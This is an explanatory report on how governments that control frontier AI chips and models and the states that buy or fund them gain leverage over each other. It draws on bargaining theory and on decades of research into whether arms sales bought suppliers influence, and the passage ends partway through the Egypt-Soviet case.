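# Leverage between governments that sell frontier AI and the foreign states that buy or fund it

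## What gives a selling or a buying government leverage?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers export controls on civilian and dual-use goods. In July 2026 it allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and certain companies to receive advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips without a licence, and the UAE reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States (BIS, 2026).

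Governments have long traded fighter aircraft, warships or loans for money, military bases or diplomatic support. More recently they have begun to bargain over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the chips and data centres needed to train and run them. A few companies make it, and the US government can forbid the export of much of it. Some of the foreign states that want it are rich enough to buy it in bulk, or to buy part of the companies that develop it. Each side can therefore hope to get something from the other besides the price. Whether it succeeds depends on who would suffer more if the deal fell through, which is hard to judge from the relative size of the countries alone.

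### The parties

"Seller" can mean either a government or a company. The supplier government can permit or forbid the export. For the most advanced AI chips, this is usually the United States, acting through BIS. The selling company makes the product and collects the money, as Nvidia does for most AI chips, Microsoft for rented computing, and OpenAI for models. Nvidia wants to sell to any customer that can pay, but a supplier government may prefer to refuse a good customer or require it to do something first. The government has no chips of its own to offer, though, and the company cannot legally ship without the government's permission.

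Buyers are just as varied. A government may buy for its own ministries or through a firm it owns. In November 2026 the United States approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar. Up to 200,000 of them will go to data centres in Qatar that American companies own, and the rest to QAI, the Qatari state's AI company, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds such as Abu Dhabi's Mubadala and the Qatar Investment Authority, typically buy shares in AI developers rather than their products. The term "sovereign buyer" covers any foreign government, or company or fund it controls, that buys AI chips, services or shares.

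Some firms are hard to assign to the selling or the buying side because they may have ties to both. G42, the UAE's main AI company, answers to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American owners, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*.

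### What changes hands, and what a seller can take back

After delivery, a seller keeps leverage only through what it can still withhold, which varies widely among the five things sold in this trade.

A supplier government cannot take chips back once they have arrived. Nvidia stated in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, so a buyer that falls out with Washington can keep using the ones it has. The supplier government can refuse the next shipment, and the selling company can stop repairs and software updates. These measures take effect slowly because the hardware keeps running, but they still give the seller leverage. Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year, and a buyer with old chips pays more for each calculation than its competitors do. US rules also restrict what the buyer may do with the chips, including reselling them abroad. To enforce those rules in another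 country, American officials need evidence and usually the host government's help.

A state that buys cloud computing rents time on machines that somebody else owns. The provider can close the account within minutes, and a supplier government with authority over the provider can order it to. The supplier's leverage is less clear if the machines are in the customer's territory, because a host government tends to gain bargaining power once a foreign investor has sunk money into buildings there. This shift is known as the obsolescing bargain.

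**Model access.** A developer such as OpenAI keeps the model on computers it controls and sends back answers to each request, so it can cut off one user, one country or everybody. A customer that is cut off keeps the answers it has already received, but anything it has built that needs new answers stops working immediately.

**Model weights** are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. After handing over the weights, a developer can sue over a breach of the licence or decline to supply the next version, but it can't remove the copy. Weights are in practice the only item on this list that a seller can't take back, although the holder still needs chips to run them.

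When a sovereign fund buys shares from an AI company, the company gets money and the fund gets a stake. The company can't cancel that stake because it has come to dislike the holder, but the US president can sometimes order a foreign investor to sell on national-security grounds, after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. If the fund sells its shares to someone else, the company still keeps the money it raised. The fund can, however, refuse to invest in the next financing round, which matters to a developer that spends faster than it earns.

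A supplier government can also take back the permission itself. The July rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, one of the agency's most favoured lists of destinations. But access to advanced chips belongs to approved entities, not to the country as a whole, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). In principle, BIS can therefore drop one company without disturbing relations with the country, which is a much easier threat to carry out than a general embargo. G42's permission to buy is also time-limited, lasting at least nine months according to the Hindustan Times report, so Washington can end it by letting it lapse.

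Buyers can also withhold what they have promised. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and an investment of that size takes years. If the Emirati government felt cheated over chips, it could invest more slowly. So at almost any moment, each side has received something it can keep but is still waiting for something the other can stop.

### Leverage, outside options and dependence

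Leverage is the ability to change another party's conduct because they would lose more than you would if the relationship ended or changed. An outside option is what a party gets if the deal fails, for example a rival supplier or another customer. Dependence is how much a party would lose if the relationship ended, which is the gap between what it has now and its outside option. David Baldwin argued for this definition of dependence in *Interdependence and Power* (1980), a conceptual study of how political scientists use these words.

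On this definition, leverage depends on which side needs the other more. If a state and its supplier depend equally heavily on each other, neither has much leverage. The definition also requires a change in conduct, and it can be unclear whether one occurred. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* reported that when BIS relaxed the chip rules for the UAE, the Commerce Department gave the country's support for the American war against Iran as one of its reasons. The support came before the chips. The UAE may have joined the war partly in the hope of getting chips, or it may have been rewarded for something it would have done anyway, and we can't tell which from the order of events.

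The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic mechanism in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which describes two ways trade adds to a state's power. The "supply effect" comes from importing things that make the state stronger in war. The "influence effect" arises when trading partners come to rely on commerce that the state can stop, and adjust their behaviour to keep it going. The influence effect grows with the partner's gain from the trade, the pain of adjusting to its loss and the difficulty of finding another market. For example, a small country might send half its exports to a large neighbour, where they make up one per cent of imports. If trade stops, the small country loses half its export earnings, while the neighbour can buy the goods elsewhere. The small country's exporters also become a lobby for good relations with the neighbour.

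Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. Germany paid more than world prices for those countries' exports. Hirschman denied that it needed this subsidy to gain power over them, though some readers have taken the subsidy to be the whole explanation. In his account, the power was latent in ordinary trade between rich and poor or big and small countries, whether or not anybody planned it, and the German policy had begun before Hitler took office because Germany lacked hard currency.

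The book made little impression at the time. The economist Barry Eichengreen recalled in March 2026 that it drew one brief summary in the *American Political Science Review*. Economists have since returned to it. Ernest Liu of Princeton and David Yang of Harvard developed a measure of how much influence a country could exert by threatening to disrupt trade. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). That result covers trade in general, and a country with less influence than expected overall can still control one product that nobody else can supply.

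Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, two American political scientists, turned Hirschman's point into a general claim about relations between states in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). They argued that most states depend on each other unevenly, and that the less dependent partner has a political resource because a break would hurt it less. They distinguished sensitivity, the harm a country suffers before it has had time to change its policies, from vulnerability, the harm that remains after it has done what it can. A health ministry whose clinics use an American model through the internet is highly sensitive to a cut-off at first. It is vulnerable only if, some months later, it still can't find another model that does the work at a bearable cost. Vulnerability matters more in a long dispute. Keohane and Nye also warned that this advantage often fails to produce results, since the parties still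 have to bargain.

Hirschman and his successors mostly studied pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, studied networks. Money, data and components move through global networks in which a few points carry a large share of the traffic. A government with legal authority over one of those points can use it against states that never signed an agreement with it. It can watch what passes through, or it can shut an adversary out, which they called the "chokepoint effect". The government also needs domestic institutions that can give the order and make companies obey. Farrell and Newman tested the argument on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, and on the internet, two cases that differ in how far American jurisdiction reaches and in whether such institutions exist. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized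 Interdependence*, defined weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

Advanced AI chips fit the description of a chokepoint fairly well. Nvidia, which designs most of them, is an American company, and BIS has both the authority and the staff to stop its exports. A chokepoint works by making everyone else's outside option bad at the same time.

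### A worked bargain

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash showed that a few reasonable conditions single out one division of the gains from a deal. It is the division that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, each measured from that party's outside option. If the parties are dividing money and value it in the same way, each gets its outside option plus half of what remains after both outside options are subtracted from the total.

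Suppose a sale of AI chips is worth 100 to the two sides together. If it fails, the seller can get 40 from other customers and the buyer can get 20 from an inferior supplier. These outside options add up to 60, so the deal creates a gain of 40. If the two sides split this gain equally, the seller ends with 60 and the buyer with 40.

| Situation | Seller's outside option | Buyer's outside option | Left to split | Seller gets | Buyer gets |
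|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Buyer finds a better rival supplier | 40 | 35 | 25 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| Other customers queue for the seller's chips | 70 | 20 | 10 | 75 | 25 |

If the buyer finds a rival supplier worth 35 to it, its share rises from 40 to 47.5, even though it buys no chips from that rival. In general, the seller gets half of the total plus half of the difference between its outside option and the buyer's, so each point that a party adds to its own option raises its share by half a point. A state that expects to make ten such purchases would gain 75 in all from the improvement, and it would be rational to spend up to that much on a domestic chip industry whose products it never meant to use. In the last row, the buyer's option is back at 20 and the seller's is 70 because other customers are waiting, so the seller gets 75.

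Both improvements at once would end the deal, because the parties' options without it, 70 and 35, would total 105, more than the deal is worth.

The equal split around outside options is open to argument. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky examined in the 1980s which real situations it describes. It suits talks that might collapse for good at any moment. If the only cost of disagreement is delay, an outside option matters only when it is better than what its holder would get without it. In that case the starting point gives each side 50, since neither 40 nor 20 is better, and the buyer's better supplier changes nothing because 35 is still less than 50. Customers willing to pay 70 do change the split, to 70 for the seller and 30 for the buyer. A mediocre alternative may therefore be worth less to a buyer than the table suggests, and much depends on whether the seller believes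 the buyer would use it.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The table shows one seller, but in practice there are two. Nvidia collects the price and the US government can veto the sale, and they have different outside options. If Nvidia has a queue of customers, a refused licence costs it little and it has little reason to complain. When demand is slack, every refusal is a lost sale, so the company will press Washington to approve, which makes it an ally of the foreign buyer. A buyer may find it easier to make itself valuable to Nvidia, with a large order or an investment, than to satisfy the government directly.

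Threats also have to be believable. At the starting point, both sides would lose 20 if the deal were cancelled, and the buyer may reasonably doubt that the seller would accept that loss for a minor concession. With other customers queuing, the seller would lose only 5 by walking away, so the threat is easy to believe. But it is also weaker, because the buyer too would lose only 5. A party can make a threat more credible by arranging for it to take effect without further action, as with a licence that expires.

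Both sides also have reason for restraint because they expect to deal with each other again. If a supplier government cuts off one customer, its other customers learn that the same could happen to them and look harder for alternatives, which weakens the supplier's position in later bargains. Farrell and Newman raise this problem when they discuss how states might overuse chokepoints and how targeted states respond. A buyer that breaks its promises similarly risks a weaker position at the next renewal. Either side has less reason for restraint if it comes to expect the relationship to end soon.

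### Wagner's objection

R. Harrison Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, argued that being able to get a better price doesn't necessarily let the stronger party get political favours too, because it has already used its strength to get that price. At the starting point in the table, the seller gets 60 and the buyer 40, but each would lose 20 if the deal collapsed, so the seller has no advantage left to exchange for a vote at the United Nations.

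The seller can still get the vote by lowering its price. Suppose the vote would be worth 12 to the seller, while the trouble it caused at home or with friendly governments would be a loss of 5 to the buyer's government. Including the vote raises the value of the deal to 107. The outside options still total 60, which leaves 47 to divide equally, so the seller's total rises from 60 to 63.5 and the buyer's from 40 to 43.5. The vote accounts for 12 of the seller's 63.5, so the seller receives 51.5 in money. This is a discount of 8.5, halfway between the buyer's loss from the vote and its value to the seller.

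Suppose the seller has its queue of customers, so that its outside option is 70. It would get 75 in money without the vote and 66.5 with it, so the discount is again 8.5. The buyer is far worse off than before, but the vote costs the seller exactly what it did when the two were closer to equal. If instead the vote cost the buyer 12 and was worth 5 to the seller, both would prefer a deal in money alone, however dependent the buyer was. Wagner concluded that economic ties yield political concessions only if trading one for the other leaves both sides better off than bargaining over money alone, and that whether it does is independent of how lopsided the trade is, or in which direction. The result doesn't depend on the equal split. He noted that it holds for any bargaining solution with an efficient outcome, meaning that no other available agreement would leave both sides better off. It also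 applies to a buyer that wants a political favour from its supplier, which is one way in which reverse leverage, the influence of a recipient over its supplier, can arise.

The objection is strong against the claim that dependence alone produces obedience. It is much weaker in some circumstances, several of which are present in the AI trade.

Some concessions are easy for one government to make and very valuable to the other. For example, a buyer government that has little need for Chinese engineers may readily agree to keep them out of a data centre, while the supplier government may regard that as the most important term in the contract.

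A more important gap arises when the party with the stronger position hasn't used it to get a better price. Wagner observed that a large state that sets its tariffs to gain the most from its trade gives up any chance of using that trade for political influence. Conversely, a state that leaves the price to private companies still has its bargaining power. Washington is roughly in that position. Suppose Nvidia and a foreign buyer agree on a deal worth 60 to Nvidia and 40 to the buyer, and the US government gains 3 in taxes and the like. If Washington refuses the licence, the buyer loses 20 and the government loses 3. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so Washington can't easily turn that advantage into money, and the comparison with a money-only deal, on which the objection depends, mostly no longer applies. Washington can instead ask for investment, political alignment or tighter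 security. Nvidia restrains it, since the company would also lose 20 and will say so.

Wagner's model also assumes that each side knows how much the other values the deal. In AI sales, nobody outside the buyer's government knows what it would pay to avoid waiting a year, and it has every reason to hide its urgency. Governments therefore try threats and delays partly to find out, and some of the threats succeed because the target misjudges them. Wagner also warned against inferring bargaining power from market prices. He wrote that in the case of oil, a foreign supplier's bargaining power may exceed its market power when supplies are interrupted and something other than price decides who gets the scarce good. Chips allocated by licence and by place in a queue seem similar.

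Wagner expected lopsided dependence to matter even less in a world of many states, since each can form other partnerships. Farrell and Newman argue that having many states offers no protection if they all have to go through the same chokepoint. Which view holds for frontier AI depends on whether a buyer refused by Washington can find comparable chips and models elsewhere.

In a 1978 essay, Hirschman qualified his own argument in a different way, suggesting that the large country in an unequal relationship has many other concerns, while the small one focuses on little else and so works harder to escape than the large one works to hold it. A supplier government that wants lasting influence from chip sales would have to keep its attention on a customer that accounts for a small part of its trade, even after administrations change and the deal's original purpose is no longer urgent.

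## Have arms sales bought influence over the states that receive them?

Political scientists have studied for decades whether supplying weapons brings political influence. Most of their work concerns the United States, the largest arms exporter of recent decades. Much of it covers the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union competed to arm the same countries.

### Why weapons should create dependence

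An air force that buys a fighter aircraft keeps buying spare parts, munitions, software, upgrades, and training for pilots and mechanics for decades. The original supplier is usually the best source, and its government can block these sales if the two countries fall out. Spindel (2023), in *Arms for influence?*, quotes a Lockheed Martin vice-president: "When you buy an airplane, you also buy a supplier and a supply ..." The executive added that the customer was really buying a political partner.

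A supplier of aircraft has more to withhold after delivery than a supplier of AI chips, because an air force that runs out of spare parts has to ground its aircraft.

How much this matters depends on the customer. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) lists the sources of dependence, drawing mainly on a 1988 book by Christian Catrina. A state is more dependent if it fears attack, cannot make its own weapons, buys from few suppliers, has few alternative suppliers, and can't maintain its equipment alone. Rifles are easy to replace because factories all over the world make them, but only a handful of countries build advanced fighters. Changing supplier also means new training and new maintenance depots, and the new aircraft may not work with the radars and missiles the country already has. Meanwhile, the old supplier may stop supporting the equipment still in service.

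If the theory is right, states that depend heavily on one supplier should do more of what it wants.

### Counting the attempts

In *Arms as Influence*, Sislin (1994) collected 191 attempts by the United States between 1950 and 1992 to use arms to change a recipient's conduct. He classed each as a success or failure and tested sixteen possible reasons for the outcome, covering the attempt, the recipient, the supplier, relations between the two, and the international situation. He used logit analysis, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of success when the others stay the same.

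Washington succeeded in 80 of the 191 cases, or 42 per cent. It succeeded more often when it offered promises or rewards, when it wanted a change in foreign policy, and when the recipient had a civilian government. It also succeeded more often when it supplied more of the recipient's arms, and in the first half of the Cold War, when American power was generally greater.

The result for the share of arms is what the supplier's theory predicts. The advantage of rewards fits Wagner's argument better, since a reward is given in exchange for a concession. But Washington may well have kept threats for recipients it had already failed to persuade, who would have been harder to influence.

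*Risky Business* (2018), a paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants the United States to sell far fewer weapons, objected that many of Sislin's successes were simply purchases. Washington had used arms to get access to military bases in 20 cases, to get raw materials in 5, and to get a country to buy more American weapons in 5. Cato calculated that the success rate without these 30 cases was 31 per cent (50 out of 161), which means it removed the purchases that succeeded but left in any that failed. If Washington ever tried to buy a base with arms and was refused, the success rate for other kinds of demand was higher than 31 per cent.

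Whether a base should count depends on how influence is defined. Granting a base is a response to leverage if the host fears losing its weapons, but only a sale if the host charges the going price. Neither the 42 nor the 31 per cent figure is adjusted for recipients that would have done what Washington wanted anyway.

### More aid, less cooperation

*US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (Sullivan, Tessman and Li, 2011) examines whether governments that received more American military aid between 1990 and 2004 cooperated more with the United States in general, rather than whether they met particular demands. It measures cooperation with events data, which turn reports of what governments say and do to one another into scores.

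They compared three theories. Under "Arms for Influence", recipients cooperate more as aid rises. Under "Lonely Superpower", leaders who take a lot of American help defy Washington so that their own people and other governments don't think they are puppets. Under "Reverse Leverage", Washington gives more aid to states it needs, perhaps for oil, intelligence or bases, and a government that knows it is needed can ignore Washington's wishes.

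Simply comparing aid with cooperation would be misleading, because the donor chooses who gets the aid. The three researchers controlled for how similar each recipient's preferences already were to America's, so that existing similarity would not be mistaken for an effect of aid. Some of their models jointly estimated how aid and cooperation affect each other. Others, known as Heckman selection models, accounted for recipients not being a random sample of countries.

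More US military aid was associated with significantly less cooperation with the United States, with limited exceptions. Patricia Sullivan summarised these results in the Scholars Strategy Network's *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?* and judged them largely consistent with reverse leverage. Governments that received aid were less cooperative than governments that received none. Some recipients became more cooperative as their aid increased, but formal US allies were less likely to do so.

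Washington also did the opposite of what the supplier's theory requires. Aid tended to fall in the years after a recipient cooperated more, and often rose after it cooperated less. A recipient that noticed this pattern would have had little reason to fear a cut-off.

These results are about aid, not sales. A donor saves money by cutting off aid, whereas a supplier's companies lose money when it stops sales. Cutting off aid also hurts the recipient more, because a paying customer could spend the same money elsewhere. On the bargaining model, aid should therefore give more leverage than sales, and if aid gave so little after 1990, sales are unlikely to have given much more.

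### How the recipient gains the upper hand

Reverse leverage usually depends on the recipient having something it can withhold. *Looking For Leverage*, a dissertation on American security cooperation in Africa, examines how Ethiopia, Zaire and Uganda bargained with Washington using intelligence links, military bases and their willingness to send troops abroad. The United States may have more trouble replacing such a partner than the partner has finding another arms supplier.

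Supplying arms can itself create this need. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, points out that weapons usually come with training, maintenance and joint exercises. Once American planners count on the recipient's forces to do part of the work, they have an interest in keeping those forces well supplied, and the recipient can cite that interest when asking for more.

Jennifer Spindel, a political scientist at the University of New Hampshire, identified another form of leverage, which doesn't depend on having a base or oilfield. In what she calls "loyalty coercion", a junior partner complains that its patron is abandoning or mistreating it, hoping that other allies will start to doubt the patron too. Spindel says an attempt requires a patron that believes its treatment of one ally affects its commitments to the rest, and an audience that the patron cares about. Success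 depends on the junior partner's record, because a state that has worked against its patron can hardly claim to be the injured party. The patron can respond by giving its own account of events or by sending weapons, which are highly visible.

Spindel traced this process in American archives for two Cold War clients. Taiwan had a defence treaty with the United States and had offered its bases for the war in Vietnam. When Washington opened relations with mainland China in 1971, Taiwanese officials complained that this was no way to treat an ally and warned that America's friends elsewhere were watching. Henry Kissinger thought that, strategically, "The US does not need Taiwan," but he worried about how a sudden reversal would affect other countries. In December 1972 Washington let Taiwan build the F-5E fighter, after leaving the request unanswered for a year and a half. It supplied F-104 fighters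 in 1975, and its arms sales to the island rose from $139.4 million in 1977 to $209 million in 1980, even though it broke off diplomatic relations in between.

Pakistan used similar language. In 1955 Mohammed Ayub Khan, later Pakistan's president, told an American official that other governments in the region were also beginning to distrust the United States. But Pakistan kept making overtures to China and openly threatened to look for arms elsewhere, so its claims of loyalty had little effect. Washington pursued closer relations with India in the 1960s despite Pakistan's objections.

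The Taiwanese case is strong evidence that a patron's worry about its reputation can outweigh its own plans, because the documents show American officials saying so in private. It is weaker evidence that the worry was decisive, because Taiwan also had many supporters in Congress, which wrote continued arms sales into the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979. Pakistan had some influence too, since it received F-104s in 1961 after asking seven times in two years. Two clients of one superpower are enough to show that loyalty coercion happens, but too few to show how often.

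### Buying independence

A recipient can also weaken its supplier's hold by buying from several countries, but this reduces its military performance. Isaac Jenkins calls this a trade-off between autonomy and efficacy. Weapons built to one standard share parts, data and training, and their crews can fight together. No single government can ground all of an air force that flies American, French and Russian aircraft, but that air force needs three sets of mechanics and spare parts, and its aircraft may be unable to exchange information.

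Jenkins (2019), in *Arming Strategies and State Behavior*, argued that states accept this loss when they fear that a supplier will abandon them in a dangerous moment. He scored how widely each state spreads its arms imports and found that states with reason to fear a threat were more likely to diversify. He also expected diversified buyers to start military disputes more often, and his test results were consistent with this. He expected these buyers to do well in limited fighting and worse in a long war against a capable enemy.

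Spreading orders among several suppliers may not make a state more aggressive. A government that is already planning an attack has good reason to find several suppliers first, and Jenkins himself argued that states diversify so that they can use their weapons offensively. In either case, the supplier has the least control over the customers it would most like to restrain.

*The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation on Iraq from 1958 to 1982 and Pakistan from 1947 to 1981, uses records from six supplier countries to examine what happens when a supplier stops deliveries. It argues that the client's response depends on whether it has another source for the weapons it needs and whether it thinks the patron is reliably committed to its security.

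The combinations produce four responses: acquiescence, bargaining, endurance and diversification. Presumably, a client that trusts its patron acquiesces if it has no alternative supplier and bargains for better terms if it has one. A client that distrusts its patron would diversify by moving to the new supplier if there is one, and otherwise endure the shortage and refuse the demand. Both countries responded broadly as the theory predicts, in several episodes each. When a client talks of buying elsewhere, its supplier may therefore be facing either a negotiating tactic or a real plan to leave.

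Evidence from changes of government suggests that arms ties are sturdier than suppliers often assume when they expect any interruption to end the relationship. Mehrl (2025), in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, expected orders to fall when a recipient changed its leader, since new leaders are more likely to leave alliances, change their votes at the United Nations and find new trading partners. He examined pairs of countries, year by year, from 1950 to 2022, keeping only pairs in which the recipient had recently ordered major weapons from the supplier. He compared each pair with itself over time, so that lasting features such as distance or a common language could not distort the result.

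A new leader had no statistically significant effect on arms orders in Mehrl's main models. When a different party or ruling group took over, the probability of an order fell by about 1.5 per cent in the fullest version of the analysis, a change he regarded as negligible. He also found no general drop in autocracies, in highly personal dictatorships, or when he looked only at each recipient's largest suppliers.

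Mehrl suggested that suppliers keep selling arms after a coup to carry their influence over to the new leadership, but he left the idea for others to test. Continued sales also fit the supplier's theory because a new government inherits its predecessor's aircraft and has to maintain them. But the sales do not show that the supplier gets anything in return. Both governments have to agree to an arms order, and if a supplier won't pause sales even after a coup, its other customers may conclude that it never will.

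### Why the effect is hard to measure

A threat to cut off arms supplies works best when clients give way before the supplier makes it. Suppose a supplier has 100 clients, each considering something the supplier would dislike. Sixty drop the idea because they fear losing spare parts. The supplier threatens the other 40, and 14 give way. A researcher who counts only explicit threats will record 14 successes out of 40, or 35 per cent, although the arms relationship changed the conduct of 74 of the 100 clients.

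Sislin's data could understate American influence in this way, but they could also overstate it, because Washington had little reason to press a government that was certain to refuse.

Comparing recipients with other states is hard for a different reason, because Washington may give a lot of military aid to an uncooperative government next to a war zone and none to a reliable friend that doesn't need it. Aid will then be correlated with poor cooperation even if every dollar improves the recipient's behaviour. Sullivan and her colleagues' statistical adjustments reduce this problem, but they can account only for what researchers can measure or model, and a country's importance to Washington is hard to quantify.

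Scholars still disagree about what the pattern means. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, starts from the same negative correlation, here between conditional military aid and security cooperation, but argues that such aid only appears to fail. It explains counterterrorism assistance as a kind of insurance. Insurance pays out most where things go wrong, so if aid works this way, large sums in troubled places don't prove that the aid is wasted.

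Measures of compliance are also crude. Researchers often use votes in the UN General Assembly because nearly every state casts them and they are easy to count. Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025) used these votes in *Hegemony and International Alignment* to argue that dominant powers bring other states into line, but acknowledged that the votes cover a narrow set of issues and change little over time. A government may vote against Washington on dozens of resolutions and still grant it something far more important, such as the use of an airfield.

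UN votes are a fair test of a policy meant to change them. Congress authorised the Reagan administration to reduce aid to states that repeatedly opposed the United States at the UN, and the administration did so in about 20 cases in 1987 and 1988. According to the Cato paper, a later analysis found no link between these changes in American support and how the recipients voted. Because the United States made the threat openly and carried it out, successes that went unseen can't easily explain why the policy failed with the states it punished.

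Events data capture more kinds of behaviour but score them all on one scale. Sullivan cites as a clear benefit the 2,000 soldiers Georgia sent to Iraq after Washington greatly increased its aid. In a general cooperation score, months of ordinary diplomatic exchanges could obscure a contribution like this.

### What arms sales can do without obedience

Defenders of arms sales can therefore concede that weapons rarely produce general loyalty and still make a good case, because a supplier may want only one base or 2,000 soldiers.

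*Hegemonic Competition with Carrots and Sticks* (Meyer and Wesseler, 2025) models two rival powers competing for other countries with payments and economic threats, then estimates the effects from Cold War data. Both tools brought countries into closer alignment, but they were expensive. The study covers economic tools in general, so it supports the idea that influence can be bought but doesn't show that arms are a good way to buy it.

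The most persuasive argument for selling arms is that it keeps a rival from making the sale. If the United States supplies a country's air defences, Russian technicians don't spend the next twenty years on its bases. Jenkins raised this concern about Turkey's purchase of the Russian S-400 missile system, whose maintenance crews might learn about NATO equipment. Keeping those crews out would help Washington even if Turkey agreed with it about nothing else.

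A supplier that wants to keep rivals from arming its customer gives that customer a threat to use. In the mid-1960s King Hussein of Jordan repeatedly told American officials that he might accept Soviet weapons. They believed he was really pro-Western, and they worried about relations with Israel, but they still felt they had to arm him. The Stimson Center questions how much a rival would gain from stepping in. Washington's own arms sales give it unreliable influence, so it is odd to assume that Moscow or Beijing would do much better with the same customers.

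Supporters also hope that arms sales will let the supplier restrain how a customer uses its weapons. The supplier has its best chance once fighting starts, since few governments have enough munitions for a long war without fresh deliveries. A study of arms transfers from 1950 to 1995, which the Cato paper cites, found that weapons seemed to somewhat restrain the major powers' allies, but in other cases made recipients significantly more likely to start a dispute. American arms did not stop Iran, Turkey, Indonesia or Morocco from invading their neighbours.

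Supervision after the sale was also thin. In 2016 the State Department office in charge handled more than 38,000 export applications. Nine employees and three contractors in Washington ran its programme for checking what happened to the weapons, and embassy staff abroad carried out the checks.

### When arms have given the supplier influence

Suppliers have gained the most influence when the customer had few alternatives. Sislin found that Washington had more success when it provided a larger share of the customer's arms, and the Chicago dissertation treats the client's alternatives as one of the two factors that determine its response. The Institute for Global Affairs' *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?* (2026) argues that America's junior partners had few other protectors during the Cold War and risked abandonment if they refused its demands, whereas now they can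 credibly threaten to hedge with other powers. More sellers also compete for their business.

The recipient's leaders have to be able to survive meeting the demand. They tend to put their own hold on power and their country's safety ahead of outside pressure, according to Cato, which fits Sislin's finding that foreign policy was easier to change. The scale of the punishment also matters. The Stimson Center argues that a narrow suspension or a condition designed for one problem is less likely to drive a customer away than a general embargo, which may leave it no choice but to leave.

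Suppliers also have to be willing to stop supplying. The Institute for Global Affairs argues that military aid influences partners most when it comes with conditions, and that Washington mostly relies on persuasion because it fears losing them. This is compatible with the negative correlations, since a state can receive a lot of aid without facing any enforced demand. The United States has been similarly reluctant to withhold sales. *Power, Profit, or Prudence?* (Thrall, Cohen and Dorminey 2020) found that strategic and economic considerations drove American arms sales after 2001, with no evidence that the risk of harm made a difference. Of 1,970 sales notified to Congress under the Arms Export Control Act, Congress had passed a measure to block only one, to Saudi Arabia in 2019. A buyer that knew this record could reasonably doubt a warning that sales would stop.

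These conditions seldom occur together. A state in danger needs weapons most and so should be easiest to influence, but its supplier is then most reluctant to weaken it. Jenkins also found that such states spread their orders among suppliers in advance, so by the time one supplier is ready to use its leverage, the state may depend on it less.

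## In which arms deals did the buyer gain the upper hand?

Averages across hundreds of recipients can't explain how a particular buyer got its way, but six disputes are known well enough to follow the bargaining. Moscow was the supplier in the first and Washington in the other five. Each case covers what the supplier wanted, what alternatives the buyer had, what the supplier stood to lose by stopping deliveries, and what happened.

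### Egypt and the Soviet Union

Israel destroyed much of Egypt's army and air force in June 1967, and the Soviet Union rebuilt them. Within six months Moscow had replaced almost 80 per cent of the lost aircraft, tanks and artillery, according to *The Russians Are Going* (Daigle, 2004). In return it wanted influence in the Arab world and facilities for its Mediterranean fleet. By 1971 it had 30 reconnaissance and anti-submarine aircraft in Egypt, along with ships and naval staff in three ports. Soviet military personnel there peaked at more than 15,000, according to *The Russian Ouster* (1972), a secret CIA assessment.

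In July 1972 President Anwar Sadat ended the mission of the Soviet experts in Egypt and took over the installations built since 1967, even though all of Egypt's arms came from the Soviet Union. The CIA's *The Expulsion from Egypt* (1972), written six weeks later, suggests that Moscow had thought Sadat "needed them more than they needed him."

The analysts expected Moscow to put up with the insult of having its experts expelled. Moscow could have cut off supplies, but they thought pressure had only a slight chance of success and might drive Egypt further away. Soviet ships also still used Egyptian ports for repairs and resupply, and no other Arab state on the Mediterranean was likely to offer as much. The analysts therefore predicted that Moscow would keep delivering spare parts and the weapons already under contract. According to the Yugoslav Embassy in Cairo, an Egyptian diplomat gave another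 reason for Egypt's confidence. He claimed that the Soviet experts had trained Egyptians so well that the decision was easy.

Accounts of Sadat's motive conflict. In the usual version, Moscow had refused him the offensive weapons he needed to retake Sinai from Israel because it cared more about improving relations with Washington. The CIA doubted this at the time and suspected that Sadat was using the refusal as an excuse not to start a war. Its analysts put more weight on Egyptian resentment of the Soviet presence, especially among army officers, and on Moscow's failure to get any of Sinai back by diplomacy.

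Daigle used recordings of President Richard Nixon's conversations to argue that Sadat was seeking American help. In May 1971 Sadat had promised Secretary of State William Rogers that Soviet ground troops would leave within six months of an interim settlement with Israel. Nixon suspended aircraft supplies to Israel that June, partly to bring this about.

Ginor and Remez (2017), in *Fake history*, dispute the usual account of the expulsion. They put the number of advisers attached to Egyptian units at less than a third of 15,000, and point out that Moscow evacuated these advisers' families just before the war of October 1973. According to an article on the History News Network, the Soviet foreign minister had in September 1971 made Nixon an offer almost identical to Sadat's. If Moscow was already willing to withdraw its combat units, Sadat took less from it in 1972 than his announcement implied.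 The later stages of the quarrel are better evidence of what each side could do to the other.

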